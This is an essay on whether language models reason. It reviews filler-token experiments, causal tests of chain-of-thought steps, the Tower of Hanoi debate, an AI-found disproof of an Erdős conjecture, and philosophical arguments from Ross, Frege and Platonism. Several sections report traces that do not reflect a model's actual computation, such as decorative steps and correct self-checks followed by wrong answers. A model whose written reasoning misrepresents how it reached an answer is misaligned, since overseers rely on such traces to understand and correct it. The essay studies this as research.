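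Some larger models now answer more accurately when given filler text, without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put dots or other filler between a question and its answer. On systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The gains on other tasks were smaller. A third large model, Qwen 3 480B, improved on one task but not on addition.

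Brauer and colleagues also looked at the models' internal activity. One task was to add two numerical facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6). The researchers could typically read the first number from the activity at the early dots, the second from the activity at later ones, and the total just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, the two numbers were still there but the total was missing. Copying the activity at the dots from one question into another made the model much more likely to give the first question's answer, so it was using what it had computed at the dots.

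The model does arithmetic as it processes the dots, even though they have no meaning. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps in words instead, each intermediate value appeared in its internal activity just before the model wrote it down, so in that case the text was a decent guide to the computation.

### What written steps add to computing power

Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved that written steps can help a transformer in a way that dots can't. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of successive operations before it produces a token, however long the problem is. This makes some problems very hard, such as tracking a ball under one of five cups while someone swaps pairs of cups a thousand times. To say where the ball ends up, you normally have to follow the swaps in order.

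A model that writes down the ball's position after each swap can do this easily, because it can read the latest position from its own text and work out only one more swap. Dots can't record the position, because every dot is the same token whatever the network has computed. They let the network do more computation in parallel, but each parallel computation still has to fit into the same fixed number of layers.

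The formal results describe this in terms of complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results put transformers without written steps inside a class called TC⁰, whose problems split into parts that a machine can solve side by side. Pfau and colleagues explain that adding dots keeps a transformer inside TC⁰, as long as their number doesn't grow too fast with the size of the problem. Written steps can take it further. As *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) recounts, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that if the number of steps can grow as a fixed power of the problem's size, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P. These are the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of operations that grows in that way. With no limit on the number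 of steps, a transformer can simulate any computer program. (Computer scientists believe that P is larger than TC⁰.)

These proofs refute the idea that written steps never contribute to a model's computation. But they concern what a transformer could compute with suitable weights, and a trained model may not use its written steps this way. The proofs also don't require the steps to be meaningful English. To track the ball, the model needs five distinguishable tokens, and "aha", "wait" and three other words would work as well as the numbers 1 to 5. Merrill, who also co-wrote the paper on dots, told Quanta Magazine that there is "no guarantee" that a chain of thought has to be meaningful.

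The extra power doesn't require text. A looped transformer runs its layers repeatedly before writing anything. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that such a model can carry out any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds.

### Which steps change the answer?

For large models on ordinary problems, researchers usually test one step at a time. The finding that 30% to 60% of steps had minimal causal impact comes from Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*. They make small changes to the numbers in a step, ask the model for its answer at that point, and measure the change in its confidence in the answer it originally gave. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The step's score is the average size of the two changes:

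score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose that altering a step lowers the model's confidence from 0.96 to 0.95 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when they aren't. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ × (0.01 + 0.30) = 0.155. The first test alone would have made the step look unimportant, because the earlier steps already pointed to the same answer.

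Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less. On a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps barely affected accuracy, but removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it, so the answers do depend on some of the steps.

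A low score doesn't always mean that the model ignored the step. If the model spotted the error in an altered step and disregarded it, as a person would a misprint in a calculation, it would get the same result and the step would look decorative. Steps can also be redundant. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) finds that a model can often recover the correct answer after researchers interfere with an important step, because other steps contain the same information. The test with altered earlier steps reduces the problem of redundancy but may not remove it.

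Some written steps do seem to have no effect on the answer, though. Zhao and colleagues planted errors in a model's earlier steps and found that it could write a correct check of its work and still give the wrong answer. When they adjusted the model's internal activity, it used the check and gave the correct answer in up to about half of these cases.

How much the trace matters also depends on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through a trace, and compared them with a second language model that read only the text so far. On general-knowledge questions, the probes could often predict DeepSeek-R1's answer almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the probes began near chance and improved at about the same rate as the second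 model. Stopping the trace once a probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the easier questions but only 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy.

Kambhampati and colleagues say that a person's "aha" can mark a sudden change of mental state, but that models have no such state to change. But Boppana and colleagues found that sudden realisations and changes of course appeared almost exclusively in traces where the probes detected large shifts in confidence. The evidence was inconsistent about whether the words and the shifts coincided. So "aha" may indicate that the model was unsure at some stage, without marking when it found the answer.

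Other studies also find that some steps affect the answer and others don't. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) describe a point in most traces, often a single step, at which a model settles on its answer. They call the steps after it "epiphenomenal" because they leave the probability of the answer unchanged. Cutting these steps shortened traces by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. But the steps before that point can still affect the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), only 1% to 3% of wrong responses from ordinary models, and 12.4% of those from a reasoning model, were locked in from the beginning. When the prompt included a hint about the answer, however, most traces contained no step that made much difference.

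### Idle text and idle reasoning

An idle sentence in a trace shows that the model's reasoning was idle or absent only if the reasoning has to be in the text. The experiments with dots are a clear counterexample to that assumption if we are willing to call the hidden arithmetic reasoning, and a model that settles on an answer before writing anything has also computed it somehow. Puduppully and colleagues make the same point about their own results, noting that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model. (Some philosophers argue that reasoning itself is idle, even in people, but their arguments don't depend on experiments with traces.)

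A token can also be useful to a model for reasons unrelated to its ordinary meaning. Someone who ties a knot in a handkerchief to remember a dentist's appointment relies on the knot, but nobody else could learn about the appointment from it. *State over Tokens* (2025) separates "reasoning tokens", which carry the state of a computation from one round to the next, from "reasoning text", which is what a reader takes the same tokens to mean in English. If deleting a token changes the answer, the token mattered, but researchers need a more specific test to show that its ordinary meaning did.

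*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026), which locates reasoning in a model's internal states, sets out three conditions for such a test. Changing a relevant step should change the answer systematically, the same amount of computation without the content should work less well, and the model should not settle on its answer before the trace reaches it. The arithmetic experiments meet the second condition on long problems, and DeepSeek-R1 comes close to meeting the third on hard science questions. Zhao and colleagues' high-scoring steps partly meet the first. These results come from different models and tasks, so they aren't proof, but they make it hard to believe that the content of traces never matters.

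People also misreport how they reach their conclusions. Kambhampati and colleagues cite a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. Something in the shoppers' minds presumably led to their choices, but their explanations were poor evidence of what it was, just as the model's description of carrying the 1 was poor evidence of how it added 36 and 59.

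But the shoppers explained their choices after making them, while a trace comes before the answer and can affect it. In that respect a trace is more like the working someone writes out during a long multiplication, where changing a digit halfway through usually makes the result wrong. People also write things that make no difference, such as a line under a result they have already reached, and traces seem to contain both kinds of writing.

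This gives Kambhampati and colleagues a good case against calling a whole trace "reasoning", since readers can't tell from the text which steps the model used. They also describe a study in which seeing a trace or a summary of one made people more likely to accept incorrect answers. They advise checking the answer instead of trusting the trace, which is sensible wherever someone can check it. The case for dropping the word "reasoning" altogether is weaker. Boppana and colleagues contrast "performative" traces with "genuine reasoning", and they need some such word for what happens on the hard questions but not on the easy ones.

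## Puzzle failures and mathematical proofs as tests of reasoning

Someone who distrusts the trace can still judge a model by its answers, but people have drawn opposite conclusions from those answers. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that leading reasoning models failed at a well-known puzzle once it grew large enough. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that most experts had believed for nearly 80 years. An eliminativist can ask whether the word "reasoning" helps explain either result or predict what a model will get wrong next.

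### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known test in the Apple study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), is the Tower of Hanoi. This puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

Before the largest disk can move, all the others have to be on the middle peg. The player then moves the largest disk once and moves all the others again, to put them on top of it. So if M(n) is the smallest number of moves for n disks:

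M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1

This gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, or 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks. Five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

Shojaee and colleagues gave each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and none with nine disks. Giving the models the solution method made almost no difference. The models also wrote shorter traces close to the point of collapse, although they had plenty of room for longer ones. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalises to more complex problems. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, welcomed the study in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of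 the ACM.

### Was it a test of reasoning?

The best-known reply came within days from Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. One objection was that the models ran out of space. At about 10 tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks at most, and some models broke off with a remark that the list was getting too long. But as Lawsen concedes, most models collapsed before nine disks, well within the limit. Shojaee and colleagues add that in the eight-disk puzzle the first illegal move typically came at around move 40 of 255. A shortage of space doesn't explain an illegal move that early. (They still dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised paper.)

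Lawsen's objection to another puzzle, River Crossing, was more damaging. In this puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, so the models had scored zero on cases that couldn't be solved. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases, but they point out that models mostly failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 crossings.

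In a few trials, Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. Shojaee and colleagues reply that a student in a calculus exam can't hand the integrals to a computer, and that such programs are probably in the training data. Both replies have some merit, because knowing a method and carrying it out a thousand times are different abilities. People who understand long multiplication still make mistakes with 20-digit numbers.

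The collapse could also come from small errors adding up over more moves. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle. It will solve 73% of puzzles with five disks, 8% with eight and almost none with ten, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. The score can therefore drop suddenly even if the model's ability doesn't. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* argues that the Apple study overlooked mundane explanations of this kind. But a constant error rate doesn't fully explain the results, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

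### What newer models do

These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025) split the work into single moves, had several model runs vote on each, and completed more than a million steps without a mistake, enough to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. Models working alone have improved too. GPT-5-mini, a small model, solved 73% of the Tower of Hanoi problems in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025).

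The improvement has been uneven. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro did best at a logic puzzle about true and false variables, yet it failed a level of the Tower of Hanoi that DeepSeek V3.2 passed. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results came from a quirk in the training of now-obsolete models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem.

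### Points at distance 1

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly 1 apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by using longer distances within a grid. For example, 65 is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4², so a point in the middle of a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. If we shrink the grid until that distance is 1, we get about 8n pairs.

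Numbers with more of these sums do better still, and the best grids give roughly this many pairs, where C is a constant:

n^(1 + C / log log n)

As n grows, log log n grows without limit, though extremely slowly, so the exponent falls towards 1. Erdős conjectured that this would happen with any arrangement of points.

OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had proved him wrong. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above 0. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. Even this small excess contradicts the conjecture, which ruled out any fixed δ above 0. The proof replaces the square grid with number systems that have richer symmetries and uses advanced number theory to show that suitable systems exist.

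The model was built for general use rather than specifically for mathematics, and it had no extra software to guide its search. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. In that paper, Fields Medal winner Tim Gowers calls the result a milestone.

OpenAI also released what it calls an abridged version of the model's chain of thought. Quanta Magazine describes it as a "rewritten summary" that two human experts produced with the help of Codex, another OpenAI model. OpenAI has not published raw chains of thought from its reasoning models since 2024.

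### Reasoning, retrieval or shortcuts

Bubeck thinks the model reasons as a human would, and told Quanta Magazine that anyone can see this by looking at the chain of thought. But a summary that people have rewritten can't show this, because the rewriting may be what makes it read like human thought. Even the raw trace would be weak evidence, because some models do well after training on traces from the wrong problem.

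Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, a model has trained on a vast number of worked examples, and the tokens it writes before answering make it more likely to produce similar text, which it combines into a plausible solution. This works best in mathematics and programming, where developers can check solutions automatically and reward the good ones. Kambhampati thinks Apple's researchers found the limit of what the models they tested could follow from training, and that newer models have a higher limit without necessarily having learned the method.

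Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, accepts that the models work but asks whether they reach correct answers for the right reasons. In a study, her group found that models could do well on visual puzzles by using superficial shortcuts.

These views lead to different expectations:

| View | What we should expect |
|---|---|
| Human-like reasoning | A model that has grasped a method can apply it to unfamiliar material, and finds hard roughly what people find hard |
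| Approximate retrieval | Success depends on how close a problem is to the training examples, even if people would find it easy |
| Shortcuts | Some correct answers turn into wrong ones when researchers remove the clue the model relied on |

Apple's comparison of two puzzles seems to favour retrieval, but it can't separate unfamiliarity from the need to search. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make the 31 moves for five disks in the Tower of Hanoi but not the 11 crossings for three pairs in River Crossing, and Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. However, a simple rule gives each move in the Tower of Hanoi, while River Crossing requires searching among several options. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the search is small, which is true, but it is still a difference between the puzzles.

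Unfamiliar video games are a better test. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, at least two people without special training solved each of the 135 games in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which GPT-5.5 noticed that objects moved as mirror images, but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi without following up this idea. The model seems to have fallen back on the most similar things it had seen before, but people do that too, and it did come up with the right idea.

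The unit distance proof creates the opposite difficulty for the retrieval view. The model couldn't have retrieved the proof, because nobody had written one, though it could have retrieved the ideas in it, which number theorists already knew well. The Mathematical Association of America's *AI Solves an 80-Year-Old Erdős Problem* holds that the model used known ideas and added a willingness to assume that Erdős was wrong and to keep trying. It also says that a graduate student who had done the same would be a celebrity.

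If "approximate retrieval" includes combining known ideas into a proof that had eluded experts for decades, it is hard to say how it differs from what mathematicians do. Kambhampati could answer that the proof was closer to the training examples than it seems. That may be true, but somebody would have to measure the distance before seeing whether the model succeeds. Otherwise, problems could be classed as close or far according to whether the model solved them. Without such a measure, each side could also fit more impressive theorems into its own account.

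So none of these results distinguishes human-like reasoning from retrieval. A better experiment would use a model with public training data. Researchers could then choose problems that people find equally hard but that differ in how closely they resemble anything in the data, and publish their predictions before running the model.

Mitchell's question is easier to answer for a proof than for a puzzle with a one-word answer. A lucky shortcut can produce the right number, but a proof consists of the reasons for its conclusion, and the mathematicians checked those. (Whether a valid proof shows that its author reasoned is a separate matter.)

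### Does a proof improve understanding?

Someone could object that even a correct proof isn't what mathematicians ultimately want, because they solve problems to understand mathematics better. This objection doesn't deny that models reason, since how much a proof teaches mathematicians needn't depend on whether it came from flawless reasoning or a lucky guess. In the companion paper, Thomas Bloom, one of its contributors, asks whether the unit distance proof has improved our understanding of geometry and gives a "moderated yes". As some evidence for this answer, Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* reports that Bloom, Sawin and their colleagues used similar techniques to resolve another of Erdős's problems, the sum-product conjecture. We can assess what mathematicians learned from the proof without deciding whether the model reasoned.

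### Predicting failures without the word

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, predict how often models fail at long, repetitive tasks without using the concept of reasoning. They assume that a model departs slightly from an ideal program, that the small errors build up as the task gets longer, and that the model outputs a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers. One, r, measures the noise, and the other, q, is roughly the number of different ways to go wrong. If q is 2, the formula for a task of length c becomes quite simple:

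accuracy = 1 − e^(−1 / (r × c²))

With r at 0.0001, for example, accuracy is 98% for 50 steps, 63% for 100 and 22% for 200. Accuracy stays near 100% when there are few steps and then drops quickly as steps are added, much as it did in Apple's experiments.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, they shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised list of moves wouldn't help, and gave the models a rule for finding each move. Accuracy still fell as the number of moves grew, following the curve the formula predicted. They attribute the decline to an accumulation of small errors rather than a collapse of reasoning. Based on their theory, they also tried labelling each digit in a multiplication with its place so that the model wouldn't confuse it with the others. With these labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than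 the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did without them.

But the formula failed completely when Gemini 2.5 Pro added ordinary numbers. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods for different lengths. When they made it follow a single method, the formula worked again. An eliminativist can accept this explanation, since it doesn't mention reasoning. But it depends on there being a fact about which method the model follows, so someone who denied that there was such a fact couldn't use it.

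A model can solve a long puzzle and still fail a shorter version of it. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, studied a puzzle in which two rows of checkers have to swap places. They gave GPT-5.2 the winning strategy, asked for one move at a time and took a vote among repeated answers. It succeeded in 96% of runs with 16 checkers on each side, but in none with 15. It kept getting the same few moves wrong in the smaller puzzle, so voting didn't correct the mistakes. Other models tended to fail at different moves. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 work out several moves ahead wherever its answers disagreed, it solved both puzzles every time.

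Nobody could have predicted this from being told whether GPT-5.2 reasons. Pushkin and Abbé found the weak points by testing each move separately. So we don't need the word "reasoning" for puzzles like these, and "reasoning collapse" adds little to a list of the moves a model gets wrong.

The unit distance proof is harder to explain in this way. No formula predicts which conjectures a model will settle next. The MAA's account suggests a rough prediction that models will do well where known techniques are enough but few people have had the patience to apply them against expert opinion. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* likewise argues that the problem suited AI. The prediction doesn't need the word "reasoning", but it doesn't explain how the model chose the right techniques from the thousands it had read about, and "retrieval" doesn't explain that yet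 either.

Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. Engineers would lose little by adopting this attitude. They would give up the expectation that a system able to reason about one subject can reason about others, but that expectation has so far been unreliable. Someone who heard that an OpenAI model had gone further than Erdős in mathematics by reasoning would hardly have expected GPT-5.5 to fail at a game that untrained people could solve.

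## Platonism and the claim that reasoning is an idle by-product

The mathematicians who checked OpenAI's unit distance proof established that its conclusion follows from its premises, but not that reasoning produced it. Two philosophical arguments suggest that even better proofs wouldn't settle whether models reason. The philosopher James Ross argued that nothing purely physical can reason, however good its answers are. The other argument starts from Platonism, the view that numbers, propositions and logical relations exist outside space, time and causation, independently of any mind. This argument concludes that if a model reasons at all, its reasoning is an idle by-product.

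### Adding the way puppets walk

In *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992), Ross argues that some thinking is determinate in a way that no physical process can be, so some thinking isn't wholly physical. Edward Feser defends the argument in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (2013), where it has three lines:

1. All formal thinking is determinate.
2. No physical process is determinate.
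3. So no formal thinking is a physical process.

Formal thinking is the kind we do in mathematics and logic. It is determinate if it has one definite form, such as addition, and no other form that conflicts with it.

Ross thinks that to square a number, you have to do something that would work for any other number in its place. If you square 4, you get 16. Somebody adding up a shopping bill might also write down 16, but they wouldn't have squared anything. Your memory and lifespan prevent you from squaring a number too long to read, but those limits don't change what you do when you square 4. The same goes for modus ponens, the rule for arguing from "if p then q" and "p" to "q". It is valid because it can't lead from true premises to a false conclusion in any case. Thinking that was indefinite between modus ponens and some unreliable rule wouldn't be valid.

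Someone could reply that people never really add and only do something close to it. Ross calls the cost of this reply "astronomical" because it leaves no place for mathematics or logic. He also thinks the reply is self-defeating, much as critics say Churchland's denial of belief is. Denying that anyone adds requires a definite idea of adding, and having that idea is already determinate thinking.

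Ross uses Kripke's quus to argue that no physical process is determinate. He changes the example so that addition and quus give different answers only after the machine has stopped working, or even after the likely end of the universe. Even infinitely many outputs might not settle which rule the machine follows, since two rules can agree on every even number and differ on odd ones. Ross thinks a more detailed description of the mechanism doesn't help either, because a rival rule will always fit it too. He compares this with a performance of Mahler's Second Symphony, in which the score determines how the notes follow one another, but the sounds alone could fit more than one score.

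Kripke concluded that there is no fact about which function a machine computes. Ross thinks he should have concluded that the machine doesn't add. It "adds the way puppets walk", or the way a pilot flies in a flight simulator. (Kempt and Lavie take the opposite view of simulated reasoning: they think that models can solve problems by imitating thinking out loud and testing the results, and that this is a form of reasoning.)

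Ross has therefore moved from the claim that it is indeterminate whether something is adding to the claim that it isn't adding. This step needs defending, because if it is indeterminate whether someone with 10,000 hairs is bald, we don't conclude that they aren't. Ross's defence is that adding, unlike baldness, requires a definite form, so anything without a definite form isn't adding. That defence depends on his account of formal thinking.

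The physicist Robert Oerter objected that Ross's argument applies to people as much as to machines. In an exchange that Feser (2013) discusses, Oerter imagines Hilda, a human who can add. If Ross's reasons show that a computer can't add, they seem to show that Hilda can't either. Ross's paper contains an answer. If Hilda were only a physical object, nothing would determine which function she computed. But Hilda does add, so she isn't only a physical object. This is consistent, but Ross infers the difference between people and machines from his certainty that people add, rather than finding it by comparing them.

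### Dillard's objections

The philosopher Peter Dillard criticised the argument in *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011) and again in *Ross revisited* (2014). Feser answered the second paper in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought* (2017).

Dillard objects that Ross shows only that we can't tell from the physical facts which function someone computes. There could still be a fact about which function it is, and that fact could be physical. Dillard imagines "schmitosis", a process that matches mitosis (ordinary cell division) for an enormous number of divisions and then produces entirely different chromosomes. Everything a cell has done so far fits both descriptions. Yet cells do undergo mitosis, and nobody concludes from this that mitosis is immaterial.

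Feser replies that Ross's argument is about thoughts, which have meaning, and that mitosis has none. This reply fits badly with Ross's paper, which applies the same indeterminacy to falling bodies. Ross has a better answer. He accepts that cells and benzene rings are real, definite structures, but says that their descriptions include the kind of matter they are made of, whereas addition is a pure form. Dillard could still reply that the adding people do may be more like mitosis, an organised process that we can identify by its biological function, and that only the mathematical function is a pure form.

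Dillard also suggests giving up the premise that formal thinking is determinate. We could say that someone adds as long as their answers don't provoke "bizarreness reactions" in other people, such as blank stares. Feser answers with two arguments that logic teachers will recognise:

- The sky is blue or 2 + 2 = 5. But 2 + 2 isn't 5. So the sky is blue.
- If it is raining, the streets are wet. The streets are wet. So it is raining.

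Beginners find the valid argument about the sky bizarre, and they often accept the argument about the rain, which is invalid because a burst pipe could have wet the streets.

These examples show that untrained reactions are a poor guide to validity. But Dillard takes validity to be independent of anything in people's heads, and he needs reactions only to say when someone counts as following a rule. A community that includes logic teachers can judge that fairly well. Feser adds that a stare or a nod needs interpreting as much as a word does. That is true, but it is a problem only for someone who hopes that other people's reactions will reveal a hidden fact about what a person means, and Kripke gave up that hope in his own solution.

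Ross also has to explain how something *immaterial* could make a thought determinate. Kripke considered the idea that meaning addition is a basic state unlike any other, and called it desperate and mysterious. Feser defends the idea with a distinction from medieval logic. Smoke is a sign of fire, but it is also a cloud of particles, which we can describe without mentioning fire. On this view, a concept has no nature apart from what it is about, so we can't ask what else it might have meant. Feser admits that this may leave some mystery but thinks mystery is better than incoherence. That preference would be reasonable if every alternative were incoherent. Even then, the distinction describes what a determinate thought would have to be like but doesn't explain how anyone comes to have one.

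### Frege's third realm

Ross and Feser are closer to Aristotle than to Plato. For a Platonist, circularity exists whether or not there are any circles or minds. For an Aristotelian, forms exist imperfectly in particular things and become universal only when an intellect abstracts them. Feser also accepts that thinking normally needs a brain, roughly as a proposition needs a sentence to convey it. On this view, reasoning is something people do rather than an idle by-product.

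Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, is a clearer advocate of Platonism proper. In *Der Gedanke* ("The Thought", 1918), he uses "thought" for what somebody thinks, not the act of thinking it. He argues that the thought expressed by Pythagoras's theorem can't be an idea in someone's mind, like a pain or an impression of green. If it were, you would have your theorem and I would have mine, and we could never contradict each other. We would be like two people arguing over whether a hundred-mark note is genuine, when each means the note in their own pocket.

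So thoughts aren't ideas, and they aren't physical objects either, because we can't perceive them with our senses. Frege concludes that they belong to a "third realm". Pythagoras's theorem was true before anyone discovered it, just as a planet was already interacting with other planets before anyone saw it.

Frege's comparison of theorems to planets has a limit, because theorems don't exert a pull on other things as planets do. Burge (1992) says in *Frege on Knowing the Third Realm* that Frege thought numbers, functions and thoughts were outside space and time and had no causal influence. Burge adds that a real Platonist doesn't think they depend on language or any other human practice.

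(The "Platonic representation hypothesis", which researchers at MIT proposed in 2024, is a different kind of claim. It holds that neural networks come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve. Experiments can support or undermine this, and it could be true even if there were no abstract objects.)

### From Platonism to an idle by-product

Suppose a model receives the sentences "Every multiple of 4 is even" and "The number on the card is a multiple of 4", and outputs "The number on the card is even." A Platonist might then argue as follows:

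1. The conclusion follows from the premises, and this is an abstract relation between propositions.
2. Abstract relations don't cause anything.
3. So something else causes the model's next token, namely the computer's arithmetic on the text so far and the network's weights.
4. To reason is to respond to the fact that a conclusion follows.
5. So reasoning does none of the work of producing the token.

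A driver responds to a red light because the light causes something in the driver's eyes and brain. If responding to logic also requires logic to cause something, and logic causes nothing, then nothing ever responds to logic and nobody reasons. That would be a denial that anyone reasons, not the claim that reasoning is an idle by-product, since reasoning has to happen to be a by-product.

The argument needs a weaker kind of response to make reasoning a by-product. We could say that a model responds to logic if its steps match the logical relations between propositions. The network's arithmetic then produces the match, as a turning wheel produces a moving shadow. On this reading, reasoning is an epiphenomenon because the match has no effects of its own.

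But an epiphenomenon exists even though it causes nothing, so this view contradicts the strongest form of eliminativism, which holds that the word "reasoning" refers to nothing. Someone who accepts the by-product view could still advise engineers to avoid the word, on the grounds that it never helps them explain an output. That practical argument would need its own defence.

The argument also doesn't depend on how much of a trace is idle text. It would apply even if deleting any token changed the answer, because each token would affect the answer through the network's arithmetic, regardless of what logically followed from the proposition it expressed.

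### Neurons and souls

The argument applies to brains as well as computers. A neuron fires because of chemical and electrical signals, and the relation between premises and their conclusion isn't one of those signals. If this makes a model's reasoning idle, it makes Euclid's idle too. The argument therefore doesn't support dropping the word "reasoning" only for language models.

Menuge (2025), in *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI*, accepts this parallel but draws a different conclusion. Menuge classes language models and brains as "adaptive physical systems", which learn only from particular events, and argues that no such system can interact with entailment, the relation between premises and what follows from them, because entailment holds outside time. Yet logic students can follow a proof that modus ponens never leads from truth to falsehood in any of infinitely many cases. Menuge infers that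 the students have immaterial souls, which perceive abstract relations directly.

But if abstract relations cause nothing, they cause nothing in souls either. Menuge calls the soul's access to them a kind of perception, but when you see a tree, the tree helps cause you to see it. If a soul can have access to a relation that has no effect on it, we need to know why a brain couldn't.

Paul Benacerraf raised the general form of this problem in 1973. If mathematics is about things with no causal influence, and knowledge requires a causal connection with what we know, it is hard to see how anyone knows any mathematics. Burge thinks Frege would have been unmoved, and restates the problem without mentioning causes, asking why reasoning well should tell us how things are in a realm that is completely independent of our reasoning.

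Frege held that thoughts affect the world "by being grasped and taken to be true" (quoted in Rousse 2015, *Demythologizing the Third Realm*). Someone who grasps a theorem, for example, may build a bridge differently. But grasping happens in time, in a particular person, and Frege called it perhaps "the most mysterious" process of all. A defender of the by-product argument will say that neurons already explain everything grasping was supposed to explain.

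Perfect access to logical relations still wouldn't be enough for reasoning. Menuge quotes the writer C. S. Lewis, who said of the principle that things equal to the same thing are equal to one another, "I see that it 'must' be so." Lewis Carroll built a puzzle on the same principle in 1895. Achilles gives a tortoise two premises:

- Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
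- The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

The tortoise accepts both but won't yet accept that the two sides are equal. Achilles asks it to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion must be true. The tortoise agrees but still doesn't draw the conclusion. Achilles then needs another premise connecting all three with the conclusion, and then another, without end.

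Lewis Carroll's tortoise can accept every truth about what follows from what and never infer anything. To infer, a reasoner has to go from the premises to the conclusion. So reasoning has to include this step, and can't consist only in recognising a logical relation, whether a soul or a brain does the recognising. Like any other step, it has causes and effects.

### How training can favour valid rules

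A network takes valid steps, but it could just as easily take invalid ones. We need a connection between its steps and logic that doesn't require logic to affect the network causally, and training could provide it.

A model with a valid habit of inference concludes "even" whenever it reads that a number is a multiple of 4. A model with a fallacious habit concludes "multiple of 4" whenever it reads that a number is even. On numbers from 1 to 100, the valid habit is right all 25 times it applies, while the fallacious one is right for only 25 of the 50 even numbers. If developers reward correct answers, training will favour the valid habit. The reward depends on physical events, such as a program comparing two strings of text, but to explain why the valid habit earned more reward, we have to mention that it never leads from truth to falsehood.

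Menuge thinks that a model is right about logic only by accident, like someone who looks at a stopped clock at the one moment when it shows the correct time. If developers had trained it on fallacies, it would have learned fallacies. This is a good objection to the idea that imitating text is enough. It is weaker against training with checked answers, because there the fallacious habit loses reward whatever the model has read. (The developers could mark wrong answers as correct, but bad teachers can mislead people too.)

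Menuge also points out that retraining could make a model abandon modus ponens, while a student who has followed the proof would keep accepting it despite months of bad arguments. But retraining changes a network's weights directly, so it is closer to altering someone's brain than to arguing with them, and a brain injury can also take away a person's grasp of logic.

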